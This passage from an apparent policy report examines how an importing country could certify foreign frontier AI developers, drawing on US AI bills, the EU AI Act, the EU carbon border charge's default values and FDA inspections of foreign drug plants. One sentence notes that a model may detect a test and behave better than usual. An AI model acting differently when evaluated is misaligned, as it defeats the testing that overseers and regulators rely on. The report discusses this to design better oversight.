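The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes no exemption for developers that a foreign government already regulates. A developer's framework must draw on widely accepted international practices, so foreign standards could still influence what it contains. A foreign auditor could also apply to become a licensed verifier. The listed licence conditions require independence from the AI industry and disclosure of funding, but they do not mention independence from governments, which is a serious omission for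 an importer worried about a particular foreign state.

The July bill would produce much of the evidence that developer-level certification needs, but a bad assessment would not by itself keep a developer out of the American market. The government could fine a firm up to $1 million a day for breaking its own framework, refusing access or misleading the regulator, and regulations could require some corrections. The Commerce Secretary could stop a model because of a catastrophic risk only after finding that the risk was imminent. An order based on a preliminary finding would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding.

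### The December proposals

By early December 2026, Congress was considering three major AI proposals. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The comparison doesn't mention any credit for oversight by a developer's home country.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. It leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas the July text would have stopped states from imposing their own audit rules. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version.

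Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would rely on independent verifiers for the evidence. This approach is the closest to certification as an importer would use it. It also suits foreign developers fairly well, because a firm that wants approval has a reason to give a verifier access.

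The SAFE AI Act, which its three House sponsors have released as a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any internal or external use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and most of these measures would start only after 18 months. Violations would carry civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Permanent evaluators would see more than visiting auditors, but American officials could hardly work inside a foreign laboratory without the host government's consent. The strongest of the three proposals may therefore be the hardest to apply abroad.

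An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, included a voluntary federal programme for testing models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Such a programme would be valuable to Developer A if it accepted foreign firms, because A wants an official to examine its models and its home country has no official who does this.

Some members of Congress would rather judge the whole country than individual developers. According to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), Senator Josh Hawley's S.321, introduced in January 2025, would ban imports of AI technology developed or produced in China. The ban would apply to Chinese developers no matter how careful they are, and it would not affect careless developers elsewhere.

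### Rules already in force

Under the EU AI Act, a foreign provider of a general-purpose model has the same basic duties as a European one. It must document how it trained and tested the model, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most capable models. The Act presumes that these include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Providers must test the models, including by simulated attack, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the equipment it runs on. The duty to protect equipment applies even in the developer's home country, because the equipment may be in Texas or Hangzhou.

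The provider's representative in the EU must keep the technical documents available to regulators for ten years after the model enters the market. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the regulator why. Most representatives will be reluctant to do this because the provider pays them. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the disclosure statement must name people for the regulator to contact, but none of them has to be in the United States.

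The Act does not require an annual independent audit of these providers, so much of the evidence comes from the provider itself. When the Commission has doubts, it may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and request access through the model's interface or other technical means, including its source code. These powers give it better evidence about the model than about the firm's daily operations, since source code does not show whether a contractor has stolen the model's weights.

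California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster calls Illinois's law the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, so nobody yet knows how thorough they will be or whether foreign governments will trust them. How California applies its law will have consequences around the world, according to Singer, Bateman and colleagues in *Trust but Verify* (2026).

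| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main evidence about the developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Law, enforceable against these providers | Provider's documents and tests, Commission requests |
| California SB 53 | Law, in force | Published framework, incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, takes effect in January 2027 | Published framework, incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, audits start in 2028 | Annual independent audit |
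| FRONTIER Act | Proposal, since revised | Annual audit and licensed verifier in the July text |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal | Independent verification and approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Proposal, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company |

The White House is also pressing for outside checks without waiting for Congress. Its SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues. That leaves only a few weeks to find a qualified auditor, agree on access and sign a contract, let alone complete an audit.

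### Models that other companies host

Suppose a developer in a country with a weak regulatory regime publishes its model's weights, and an American cloud company downloads them and sells access to the model. The importing country must then decide whom to certify. The developer may have no office, employees or customers there. The cloud company controls the service but had no part in training the model and may not know how it was trained.

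An audit of the developer would show how carefully it tested the model before release, but not what happened afterwards, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. The importer would also need to examine the host, including its filters, its monitoring and any changes it has made to the model, since a host might run a mediocre model quite safely or make a good one unsafe.

The July FRONTIER Act handles part of this. It lists releasing an existing model's weights as an example of a substantial modification, a change big enough to call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would have to publish a new report no later than the release. An emergency order would normally cover altered versions of the model, and it would bind anyone who knowingly acted together with the developer. But a company that only hosts someone else's model is not a frontier developer under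 the bill. If it downloaded the weights on its own initiative, it could argue that it was not acting together with anyone.

Certification cannot recall a model's weights once the developer has published them. Even if the developer loses market access the next day, copies will keep running on thousands of private computers. The home state cannot recall them either, however good its regulator is. For open-weight models, the most valuable check is therefore a test before publication, when someone can still stop the release. A foreign importer will seldom hear about the model that early unless the developer already wants something from it.

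### Models that change every week

A developer may update a model days after a tester approves it. If it releases an update every week, it will release about 26 versions between a verifier's half-yearly reports and 52 between annual audits. If each update had a 1% chance of making the model unsafe without anyone noticing, the chance that the model was still safe would be about 77% after 26 updates and 59% after 52. The 1% is invented, but the decline would be a problem even at lower rates.

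The July FRONTIER Act requires a new public report only when a modification is substantial. The regulator would have to define "substantial", and a developer could make many small changes that each fell short of the definition but mattered together. As a second safeguard, a verifier must report within seven days if new information or a change to the model undermines an earlier favourable finding. The developer then has up to 21 days to send the regulator its response, and a model updated weekly could change four more times over those four weeks.

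A more practical approach is to certify how the developer makes changes. The importer would require the developer to run a fixed set of tests before every update and record the results, and an auditor would check a sample of the records. If the developer skipped the tests for 5 of its 52 updates, an auditor who picked 10 updates at random would have about a 67% chance of finding at least one of the 5. Picking 20 would raise this to 92%. Checking all 52 would be better still, and software could do much of the checking.

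The auditor also has to know that the tested version is the one customers use. A developer can record a fingerprint of each version's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. An auditor with access to the servers can compare it with the fingerprint of the model running there, but a customer using the public interface cannot.

Repeating the same tests every week may overstate how well a model behaves, because the model may detect a test and behave better than usual. An auditor can compare the test results with records of how the model behaves for real customers, but only if the developer keeps such records and lets the auditor read them. Customers may object to both.

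## What happens to firms that supply no data: the lesson of carbon border charges

An auditor can learn little about a developer that refuses to cooperate. Other developers will agree to an audit but fail to find an auditor in time. The importing jurisdiction needs a default treatment for both. The EU has one for steel and other heavy industrial goods, and 2026 is the first year it costs importing firms money.

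The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) charges importers for the greenhouse gases foreign factories released in making their goods. It is meant to prevent carbon leakage, the movement of production to countries with weaker climate rules. The EU charges for a factory's own emissions if an approved inspector has confirmed them. Otherwise it uses a figure for the factory's country. A government could copy this structure for AI, with a firm-level system and a country-level fallback.

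### From the furnace to the bill

CBAM covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. *Navigating the European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (Riddell and Bonnet, 2026), a guide for exporters, describes three steps.

1. The factory measures the emissions of the process that makes the exported product, either from fuel and material records or with instruments. It must add the emissions of certain inputs, so a maker of steel wire needs figures for the steel billets it buys. A plant that makes the same product in both a blast furnace and a cleaner electric furnace must report the average, which stops it from assigning all the clean steel to Europe.
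2. An accredited verifier visits the factory and compares its report with evidence such as fuel invoices and meter readings. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2546* (2025), the first year's visit must normally be in person, with another at least every two years. The verifier treats errors above 5% of a product's emissions as material, and can object to smaller ones.
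3. The importer declares the verified figure and surrenders one certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide it must pay for. The price of a certificate follows the EU's own carbon market. For goods imported in 2026, the deadline is 30 September 2027.

If the factory has no verified figure, the importer must use a default value for that product and country. The default is the country's estimated average emissions plus a mark-up of 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028. For fertilisers the mark-up is 1%.

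The charge on a tonne of steel is:

(emissions per tonne − free allowance) × certificate price

The free allowance exists because European producers still get some of their emission permits free. It shrinks each year and disappears in 2034. Importers can also deduct carbon prices the producer paid at home, under rules described in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026).

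### The price of silence for Vietnamese steel

Riddell and Bonnet calculate the charge for coated flat-rolled steel from Vietnam. The EU puts the country's average at 2.37 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, and the 2026 mark-up raises this to 2.607. After a free allowance of 1.454 tonnes, the importer must pay for 1.153 tonnes. At the early 2026 certificate price of €75.36, the charge is about €87 per tonne of steel, equivalent to a 12% tariff.

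They compare this with a plant that melts scrap in an electric furnace and can prove that it emits only 0.62 tonnes. Its free allowance is smaller, at 0.109 tonnes, and its importer pays about €39. The €48 saving comes mostly from the plant being much cleaner than the national average, but without verification the plant would get no credit for that. The price-reporting service McCloskey explains in an analysis on EUROMETAL, the website of Europe's steel distributors, that the EU treats steel assessed on default values as blast-furnace steel for most countries, whatever the plant uses.

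Without the mark-up, the default charge would be €69. Adding 10% to the emissions figure raises the charge by about 26%, because the free allowance stays the same.

| Year | Mark-up | Charge on the default | Charge on the scrap plant's verified figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 10% | €87 | €39 |
| 2027 | 20% | €108 | €39 |
| 2028 | 30% | €131 | €39 |

These figures hold only if the carbon price stays at €75.36. If the price were €150 in 2034, at the low end of the forecasts Riddell and Bonnet cite, the default charge would be €462 and the scrap plant would pay €93.

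Verification is still not worthwhile for every firm. GMK Center's *The European CBAM* quotes industry estimates that verification costs €5,000 to €15,000 for a small company and €50,000 to €150,000 or more for a large one. At a saving of €48 per tonne, a €15,000 inspection pays for itself after a little over 300 tonnes. For flat steel, *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026) estimates that in 2026 default values may be cheaper for a Chinese firm that exports less than 550 tonnes a year. Importers that bring in no more than 50 tonnes a year are exempt. A small exporter's lack of data is therefore weak evidence that it pollutes heavily.

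### How the EU sets the defaults

If the default were the national average, every plant dirtier than average would pay less by supplying no data. The recitals reproduced in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2025/2621* (2025) give this as the reason for adding a mark-up to that average. The Commission had no reliable data on how much foreign plants differ from their national averages, so it based the mark-up on how much European plants differ from theirs.

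The mark-up solves only part of the problem. Japan's average for the same coated steel is 2.13 tonnes. A Japanese plant that emits 20% more than that would probably do better on the default in 2026, when the mark-up is 10%, but not from 2028, when it is 30%. A plant 40% above the average could still benefit from the default after 2028, because cleaner plants lower the average on which the default is based. Its position is much the same as that of Developer B, the careless firm in a state with a strong regime.

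Exporters get the default figure for "other countries and territories" if their country has no default of its own, or if it is listed but has no value for their product, according to EUROMETAL's *EU Commission finalizes CBAM benchmarks, default values ahead of January 2026 launch*. That figure is based on the average of the ten exporting countries with the highest emissions for the product, so a lack of data about a country counts heavily against every factory in it.

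A clerical mistake can have the same effect. Officials compiled the tables in a hurry so that the rules could start in January 2026, and they left out or miscopied some values. Zambia, Zimbabwe and Albania, among others, had no figures for certain alloys, so their exporters got the "other countries" figures, which were at least as high. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1740* (2026) sets out the corrections, which took effect in August 2026 and apply from the start of the scheme. Importers had not yet bought any certificates, so nobody had overpaid the EU, though some may have signed contracts based on the wrong figures. Factories could not have avoided the wrong figures by proving their own emissions, because verifiers cannot start checking 2026 data until January 2027.

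### Too few verifiers

CBAM gives firms a strong reason to seek verification, but very few accredited verifiers were available in its first year. According to GMK Center, 24 national bodies had the authority to accredit verifiers on 10 July 2026. Eleven were ready to take applications, and only four were accepting them from outside the EU. TÜV SÜD, a large German inspection company, received its accreditation on 18 November (Pollution Online, *TÜV SÜD Receives CBAM Accreditation*, 2026). The British steel certifier CARES announced its own a week later (Haas, *CARES secures accreditation for EU CBAM verification*, 2026).

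Verifiers have about nine months, from January to September 2027, to inspect factories around the world. Shanghai Metals Market's *CBAM Costs Are Taking Effect, Verification Capacity Lags* compares roughly 403 verifiers already accredited for the EU's domestic carbon market with about 12,000 importers that had applied for CBAM status. The comparison exaggerates the shortage somewhat, because verifiers visit factories rather than importers, and many importers may buy from the same factory. European traders told McCloskey that as much as 80% of imported emissions could be reported using default values. The traders were guessing and would benefit from looser rules, but accreditation has been slow since then, which makes their estimate more believable.

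The importers' association EURANIMI has asked the EU to extend the deadline to the end of 2027. It warned of charges of €600 to €800 per tonne on default values, compared with €0 to €100 on verified data, according to SteelOrbis' *EURANIMI calls for CBAM deadline extension* (2026). For ordinary hot-rolled steel, only the worst origins come close to charges that high. McCloskey calculated €617 per tonne for Indonesia but €78 for Japan.

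The Commission had expected a shortage. Luxembourg's environment portal cites this expectation as the reason for the lower mark-ups in 2026 and 2027, and advises importers to budget using default values for 2026. It makes sense to keep the penalty for missing data low while firms cannot get their data checked.

Some factories face obstacles that more verifiers would not remove. Foreign inspectors are unlikely to visit Ukrainian steelworks during the war, so Sweden's accreditation body has agreed to accredit Ukrainian verifiers. A Chinese consultant told McCloskey that companies there might break national security rules if they gave foreign verifiers unrestricted access. Neder notes that an accredited firm can delegate the work to a Chinese firm, which may help. A clean factory in either country could still be assigned the default value for reasons unrelated to its emissions.

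### Why a firm should be able to prove its own figure

Before the EU proposed CBAM, Mehling and Ritz (2020) argued in *Going Beyond Default Intensities in an EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* for basing the charge on a producer's actual emissions instead of a default. A plant assigned a default gains nothing by becoming cleaner. If the Vietnamese scrap plant cut its emissions by another 0.1 tonnes per tonne of steel, its importer would save about €7.50 with verified data and nothing without it. A charge that ignores a clean plant's record is also harder to defend under trade rules on discrimination.

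Böhringer, Bye and colleagues simulated the world economy in *Targeted Carbon Tariffs* (2017) and found that tariffs based on each firm's own emissions reduced leakage much more than tariffs set for a whole industry, because exporters could lower their tariff by polluting less. But a real government can charge this way only if it has a reliable emissions figure for each exporter, and in 2026 the EU has very few of these.

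Cicala, Hémous and Olsen (2022) explain in *Adverse Selection as a Policy Instrument* how a government could get firms to disclose their emissions voluntarily. It charges each firm that doesn't disclose based on the average emissions of all such firms. The cleanest firms then disclose to avoid being charged for more than they emit. This raises the average for the remaining firms, which gives the next-cleanest a reason to disclose as well.

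Suppose five firms have pollution scores of 1 to 5, and each pays a charge equal to its score if it gets certified. Certification costs 0.6. A firm will therefore get certified if its score plus 0.6 is less than the default charge.

| Round | Default | Firms that certify | Firms still silent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1 and 2 | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | None | 4 and 5 |

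Firm 3 does not certify in the first round because it would pay 3.6 instead of 3. Once the first two firms have left, the default rises to 4 and certifying saves firm 3 money. The process stops when the default reaches 4.5, because firm 4 would pay 4.6 if it certified. Firm 5, the dirtiest, then pays half a point less than it should.

A 30% mark-up raises the final default from 4.5 to 5.85, and both remaining firms certify. With a 10% mark-up, firm 4 would certify but firm 5 would not, and as the only uncertified firm it would face a default of 5.5. The result also depends on the cost of certification. If it were 1.6 instead of 0.6 and there were no mark-up, only firm 1 would certify and the default would stop rising at 3.5.

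CBAM's defaults do not rise in this way, because a regulation fixes them until the Commission revises them, which it must do by December 2027. If the default were fixed at 3 with a 30% mark-up, firms that supplied no data would be charged as if they scored 3.9. Firms 1, 2 and 3 would certify, while firms 4 and 5 would stay silent and be charged for less than their true scores. The Commission has partly avoided this by starting some defaults higher. For certain products with more than 30 data points, it replaced its original estimate with the 90th percentile of the reported values, according to EUROMETAL's *Draft CBAM default values act clarifies revision logic*.

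The mechanism also depends on the government knowing the total. In the example, it can work out the silent firms' average only because it knows that all five scores add up to 15. For steel, a government can estimate a country's total emissions from that country's fuel use and steel output, even if it has never visited a particular plant.

### Steel that changes country

When defaults differ by country, traders have a reason to move goods, at least on paper, to a country with a lower default. McCloskey calculated that, with certificates at €80, the default charge would be €270 per tonne for Indian hot-rolled steel and €105 for Serbian. A trader who could make Indian steel count as Serbian would save €165 per tonne without reducing any emissions.

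The trader could lie about where the steel came from or have it processed somewhere else. Mills in Taiwan, Vietnam and Turkey buy stainless steel slabs from Indonesia and roll them into thinner products, according to Shanghai Metals Market. Most of the pollution happens in Indonesia, but the customs rules that CBAM follows may treat the finished product as coming from the country where it was rolled.

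The EU could respond by raising the default for the country that does the rolling. Shanghai Metals Market noticed that some Taiwanese stainless steel had about the same default as Indonesian steel, and interpreted this as a response to Taiwan's use of Indonesian slabs. Two days later, the EU corrected Taiwan's stainless steel values, blaming copying mistakes, so the match may have been partly accidental. Even a deliberate increase would penalize a Taiwanese mill that used cleaner slabs, unless the mill could get its emissions verified.

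Firms can also benefit from claiming not to know a product's origin. For coated flat steel, the 2026 default is 9.075 tonnes for Indonesia and 4.511 for unknown origin, so an Indonesian exporter could halve its figure by hiding where the steel was made. The EU has closed this loophole for inputs. A factory that cannot say which country an input came from must use the default of the country with the highest emissions for that input.

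In December 2025 the Commission was planning to require companies from countries with significant avoidance to use country default values for emissions, according to a lawmaker quoted in Carbon Pulse's *EU plans default emissions values for countries seen dodging CBAM, lawmaker says* (2025). CBAM would then amount to a jurisdiction-level finding for those countries, because an honest factory would lose the right to prove its own emissions when other firms in its country had cheated. The law firm HSF Kramer describes the published proposal as allowing mandatory defaults in response to abusive practices.

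EU negotiators reached a provisional deal on 1 December 2026 to revise the carbon border adjustment mechanism. EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) reports that the deal adds 417 products from 2028 and strengthens the powers against circumvention. Its summary mentions better traceability but not mandatory country defaults.

Another, more principled argument for defaults is that verified data can miss an import's effect on total emissions in its country of origin, for example if the producer engages in reshuffling (Sandbag, 2026). Sandbag, a climate group, would let importers choose default values systematically. A government that certifies AI developers would face the same difficulty with Developer C, whose exported model is much better tested than the one it uses at home.

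### Where the comparison with AI fails

CBAM works because it charges for a single quantity. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever a factory releases it, and a verifier can estimate the tonnes from fuel bills to within a few per cent. Catastrophic risk from AI has no agreed unit. One developer might guard its weights well but release a model that helps people make biological weapons, while another might release a model that doesn't but guard its weights poorly. There is no accepted way to add up these dangers, and too few disasters have happened to estimate their rates.

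Some parts of the risk are measurable, such as how often jailbreaks succeed against a model. An importer could assume that any untested model would do as badly as DeepSeek's R1-0528 did in CAISI's tests, which would give a developer with a safer model a reason to have it tested. But such a test covers only one kind of danger. Developers would work on whatever the importer measured, perhaps at the expense of security or of caution with unreleased models.

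Wrongly applying the default also does less harm to a steel plant than to an AI developer. The plant's importer pays some extra money, but the plant can still sell in Europe. An AI developer is usually either allowed into a market or shut out, so one wrongly treated as unsafe loses all its customers there.

A yes-or-no decision also removes the chain of disclosures in the five-firm example. Suppose the importer admits only firms with a verified score of 2.5 or lower. Firms 1 and 2 certify if the market is worth the cost. Firms 3, 4 and 5 have no reason to, because they would be shut out either way. They also have no reason to make improvements too small to qualify, although firm 3 might improve enough to get in. The importer never learns whether an uncertified firm scores 3 or 5.

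Exclusion is simple. The importer does not need to know the average risk of firms that supply no data, or even how to express it as a number, as long as it can recognise adequate evidence. This simplicity is probably the main reason to prefer exclusion for the most dangerous models. But safe developers may not bother to apply. If certification cost €2 million and a developer expected to earn €1 million in a small country, it would stay away no matter how safe it was.

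Mistakes are harder to correct with AI models than with steel. The EU lets steel in first and settles the carbon charge up to 21 months later, so it can correct a wrong default in August and backdate the change to January. An importer of AI models has to decide before release, because it cannot undo an attack carried out with one. A shortage of auditors is therefore more serious than a shortage of carbon verifiers.

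AI is easier to check than steel in one respect. A customs officer cannot check a declared emissions figure by examining the steel, because steel carries no trace of the emissions from its production. A government can test an AI model through its public interface without the developer's help, so it could base part of the default on its own tests instead of on an average for the developer's country.

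### Possible defaults for an unverified developer

A country-based default would be a poor choice for AI. Developer A, the careful firm in a weak-regime state, would start with a bad score but could improve it by getting certified. Developer B would start with a good score because of its home state, so it would have a strong incentive to avoid an audit that might lower that score.

A mark-up could deal with B only if developers in the same country were fairly alike. The gap between Anthropic and xAI, both American, in the Future of Life Institute's index suggests that a 30% adjustment would be far too small, although the index does not measure risk directly. The importer would have to set each country's default close to the level of its worst developer, and then the home country would hardly affect the result.

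The default could instead depend on how powerful a model appears to be. The EU AI Act's computation threshold already works somewhat like this. An importer could assume that a model above some threshold has every dangerous capability found in comparable models, until tests show otherwise. The developer would then need strong safeguards or good test results. This approach is cautious about what the model can do, but the importer still wouldn't know how well the developer protects it.

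By default, an unverified developer could be given limited access to the market rather than excluded completely. It might be allowed a limited number of customers, or be barred from selling agents that act on their own. Its access would widen as it provided more evidence, which would restore some of the reward for disclosure that a yes-or-no rule removes. However, the risk does not fall in proportion to the number of customers, since one malicious user may be enough to cause serious harm. Limited access therefore makes most sense for models whose likely harms are small and numerous, such as fraud or bad medical advice.

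An importing country could also ask for money in advance. HSF Kramer says the December 2025 proposal would let national authorities require CBAM importers to provide a financial guarantee in case they fail to surrender enough certificates. That works for a carbon bill because the authorities can estimate how large it might be. The damage from an AI catastrophe could exceed anything a developer could deposit, so a guarantee would be useful mainly for fines and smaller harms.

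Firms will try to avoid any default by changing their apparent origin. Moving Indonesian steel slabs requires a ship and a rolling mill, but a developer can copy model weights to another country in hours. The EU's rule for unidentified inputs would work well here. If a company sells a modified version of another firm's model and cannot say which one, the importer could assume the original is as unsafe as the least safe model it has tested. Companies that build on other firms' models would then press their suppliers for evidence.

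The importer should also record why a developer has no certificate. A developer that has applied and is waiting for an auditor could reasonably get limited access in the meantime, much as the EU lowered its mark-up while verifiers were scarce. A developer that refuses an audit gives the importer some reason for suspicion. If a developer's own government forbids the audit, the importer can infer little about the developer's safety from the missing certificate, but still has no evidence on which to admit it. Sweden's solution for Ukraine, accrediting local inspectors, would help only if the importer trusted them to report problems at a company their government wanted to protect.

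## What it costs to inspect firms abroad: the lesson of drug factories

An importing country that does not trust local inspectors can send its own. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medicines, visiting foreign factories and deciding plant by plant whose drugs may enter. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has followed the programme for years, so there is good evidence on how many plants the inspectors reach and what stops them from reaching more.

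### From registration to the border

Every foreign plant that makes drugs for Americans must register with the FDA and list its products. According to the FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*, 4,816 foreign drug plants had registered by the end of September 2025, including makers of animal drugs. The FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* covers only sites the agency has confirmed make human drugs for the American market. It lists 5,953 sites, about 2,600 of them abroad.

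GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) describes how the FDA ranks drug factories, since it cannot visit them all every year. The agency's drug centre scores each factory for risk, and by law it must consider how dangerous the drug could be, the factory's recalls and its past inspections. The inspection office says how many visits its staff can manage, and the centre gives it a list of priorities. The FDA also inspects some factories before it approves a new drug, and others after a complaint or another sign of trouble.

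FDA inspectors ask for the most senior person on site, watch production, read procedures and records, and discuss their findings with the plant each day, as Eglovitch reports in *FDA official* (2026). The FDA then puts the inspection in one of three classes. "No action indicated" means the inspectors found little or nothing wrong. "Voluntary action indicated" leaves the plant to fix its own problems. "Official action indicated" means the problems are serious enough for the agency to step in. The agency can refuse to approve drugs made at the plant or issue an import alert, which lets border officials detain the plant's shipments without testing them.

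Refusals are fairly common. The FDA looked back at nearly 10,000 recent applications that depended on a plant assessment and found that it had held up 12% of them because of problems at the plant. In more than half of those cases, the plant already had a bad record, or was about to get one, when the company applied.

By default, a foreign drug plant keeps its access to the American market until the FDA finds a reason to take it away. Some over-the-counter drugs need no approval before they go on sale, so a plant that makes only these can supply Americans for years before an inspector sees it. A country that copied this rule for imported AI models would admit every developer it had not yet examined.

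### How many plants the inspectors reach

GAO reports inspections by fiscal year, which ends in September, and the number of plants as of January 2024. The last column is calculated from those figures.

| Country | Plants | Inspections, 2019 | Inspections, 2021 | Inspections, 2023 | 2023 inspections per 100 plants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | 592 | 305 | 9 | 212 | 36 |
| China | 487 | 167 | 25 | 90 | 18 |
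| Germany | 195 | 69 | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Canada | 130 | 70 | 0 | 33 | 25 |
| Japan | 124 | 51 | 8 | 32 | 26 |
| Switzerland | 77 | 29 | 1 | 37 | 48 |
| Other foreign | 1,158 | 286 | 15 | 197 | 17 |
| All foreign | 2,763 | 977 | 59 | 621 | 22 |
| United States | 1,980 | 694 | 306 | 444 | 22 |

In 2023, the FDA inspected foreign plants about as often as American ones. At 22 inspections per 100 plants, the average plant would be inspected every four or five years, and a plant with a low risk score might wait much longer. The rate was similar in 2025, when the FDA made 546 foreign inspections, or about 21 per 100 foreign sites, not counting visits made before a drug's approval. Ivy Sweeney, a senior official in the inspectorate, said in March 2026 that the agency had not managed to make routine visits every two years, according to Eglovitch.

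The shortfall is much larger for food. Flynn (2026), in *Today's Topic*, reports that the FDA averaged 917 foreign food inspections a year from 2018 to 2023, less than 5% of the target of 19,200.

In 2020 the FDA's inspections of foreign drug factories almost stopped. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022) reports three foreign inspections between March and the start of October, compared with more than 600 in the same months of each of the two previous years. The FDA made another 18 by April 2021. An importer could still test an AI model over the internet during a pandemic, but a war or a visa dispute could end visits to a developer's offices just as suddenly.

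Because of the missed visits, overdue plants took the place of plants with higher risk scores in the FDA's inspection plans for years. Plants that the FDA had never inspected, or had not inspected for five years, made up 30% of its planned routine inspections in fiscal 2020, 49% in 2021 and more than 80% in 2022, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *FDA & Foreign Mfg Inspections*. The FDA responded by shortening its visits to some low-risk plants, and in fiscal 2024 the share of higher-risk plants in its plan rose for the first time since the pandemic began.

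By then the main constraint was a shortage of investigators. In June 2024, 37 of about 230 posts in the general pool of drug investigators were vacant, a rate of 16%, up from 9% in November 2021. Vacancy rates were higher in the FDA's foreign offices, where four of seven investigator posts in India and seven of nine in China were empty. Between October 2021 and June 2024, the agency hired 105 investigators into the general pool and lost the same number. The new hires could not immediately replace those who left, because an investigator typically needs two or three years of experience before inspecting alone abroad.

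Officials said travel was the biggest reason investigators left. They told GAO about one who left home on a Thursday and travelled 41 hours to reach a Chinese plant for a Monday inspection. Another investigator described being assaulted on a foreign trip. Higher pay would solve only part of the problem. Most of those who left the general pool stayed in the FDA, and at least 42% of those who moved to its other centres kept the same salary. In March 2026 the inspectorate had just over 200 staff and hoped to add about 45.

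Foreign inspections also cost more. In 2025, the FDA spent an average of about $78,000 on each foreign inspection of a drug or medical device plant and $52,000 on each domestic one, not counting money from industry fees. At that price, visiting all 2,600 or so foreign sites every year would cost about $200 million. The agency spent $77 million from the same budget on foreign drug and device inspections combined.

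### Notice, interpreters and visas

A visit abroad may also reveal less than a visit at home. Inspectors usually arrive at American plants unannounced, while foreign plants have had up to 12 weeks' notice. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, a GAO official told Congress that this notice gives plants time to correct problems, so investigators are less likely to see how they normally run. In 12 weeks, a plant could clean a production line and fill the gaps in its records. An AI developer would need less time. Developer B, the careless firm whose contractors can copy its model weights, could withdraw their access the day before an audit and restore it the day after. Old access logs might reveal this, if B kept them.

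The FDA had practical reasons for giving notice. Sweeney (2025), in *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates*, lists visas, travel arrangements, staff safety, translators and the high cost of a foreign trip. The agency also wanted to be sure the right people and records would be available, because a trip that found the quality manager away would waste public money.

Language is another weakness. Investigators have generally relied on the plant to provide an interpreter, who may soften an awkward answer or leave part of it out. The FDA designed a pilot for mainland China that would compare plant-supplied interpreters with State Department ones over 34 to 119 inspections. In July 2025 the agency told GAO that it could not start the pilot until it received the resources. Machine translation should now make it easier to check documents, but interviews still require an interpreter whom both sides accept.

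The most serious weakness is that the FDA has no power to enter a factory in another country. Its inspectors present a formal notice of inspection in the United States, but according to Sweeney they do not issue one abroad unless the plant is a US military facility. They need a visa from the host government and the plant's cooperation. The FDA can punish a plant that refuses, because the plant wants to sell to Americans. In 2026 it sent warning letters to two Chinese ingredient makers that had refused its requests for records, as RAPS reported in *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight*. The FDA has no similar leverage over a government that is slow to issue a visa.

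### Surprise visits in India and China

In March 2022 the FDA began a pilot to find out how much advance notice matters. It planned about 250 unannounced inspections and about 250 announced ones at drug plants in India and China. An inspection counts as unannounced if the plant gets no more than 72 hours' notice, and some plants get less than an hour. Plants in the announced group get at least eight weeks.

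Surprise visits use more staff because the FDA decided to send two investigators, for safety, instead of the usual one. Some trips also go wrong. In the first phase in India, one plant had gone out of business, and staff at another, which was already under an import alert, said it was not ready for an inspection. In both cases, the investigators went to a different plant the next day.

By May 2024 the FDA had started 114 pilot inspections in India but only 28 in China, where travel restrictions, a new visa process and new laws on espionage and national security had slowed the agency down. The pilot was about 61% complete in October 2025 and 62% in March 2026.

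The agency expanded surprise visits without waiting for the results. In May 2025 FDA announced that it would use them more widely at foreign plants making food, medicines and other medical products. Its commissioner, Martin Makary, said advance notice had given foreign companies a "double standard". The agency also planned to clarify that investigators should refuse lodging and transport from the companies they inspect. Before fiscal 2026 had ended, FDA (2026) reported that the unannounced share of inspections by its foreign offices had risen from 47% to 87% in India and from 19% to 61% in China. RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026* confirms that the number of these visits also grew.

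These figures show that the FDA can make surprise visits on a large scale, even in China, but not that such visits find more problems than announced ones. The FDA was still evaluating the pilot in October 2025, and the figures it has released since then concern how often it arrives without notice.

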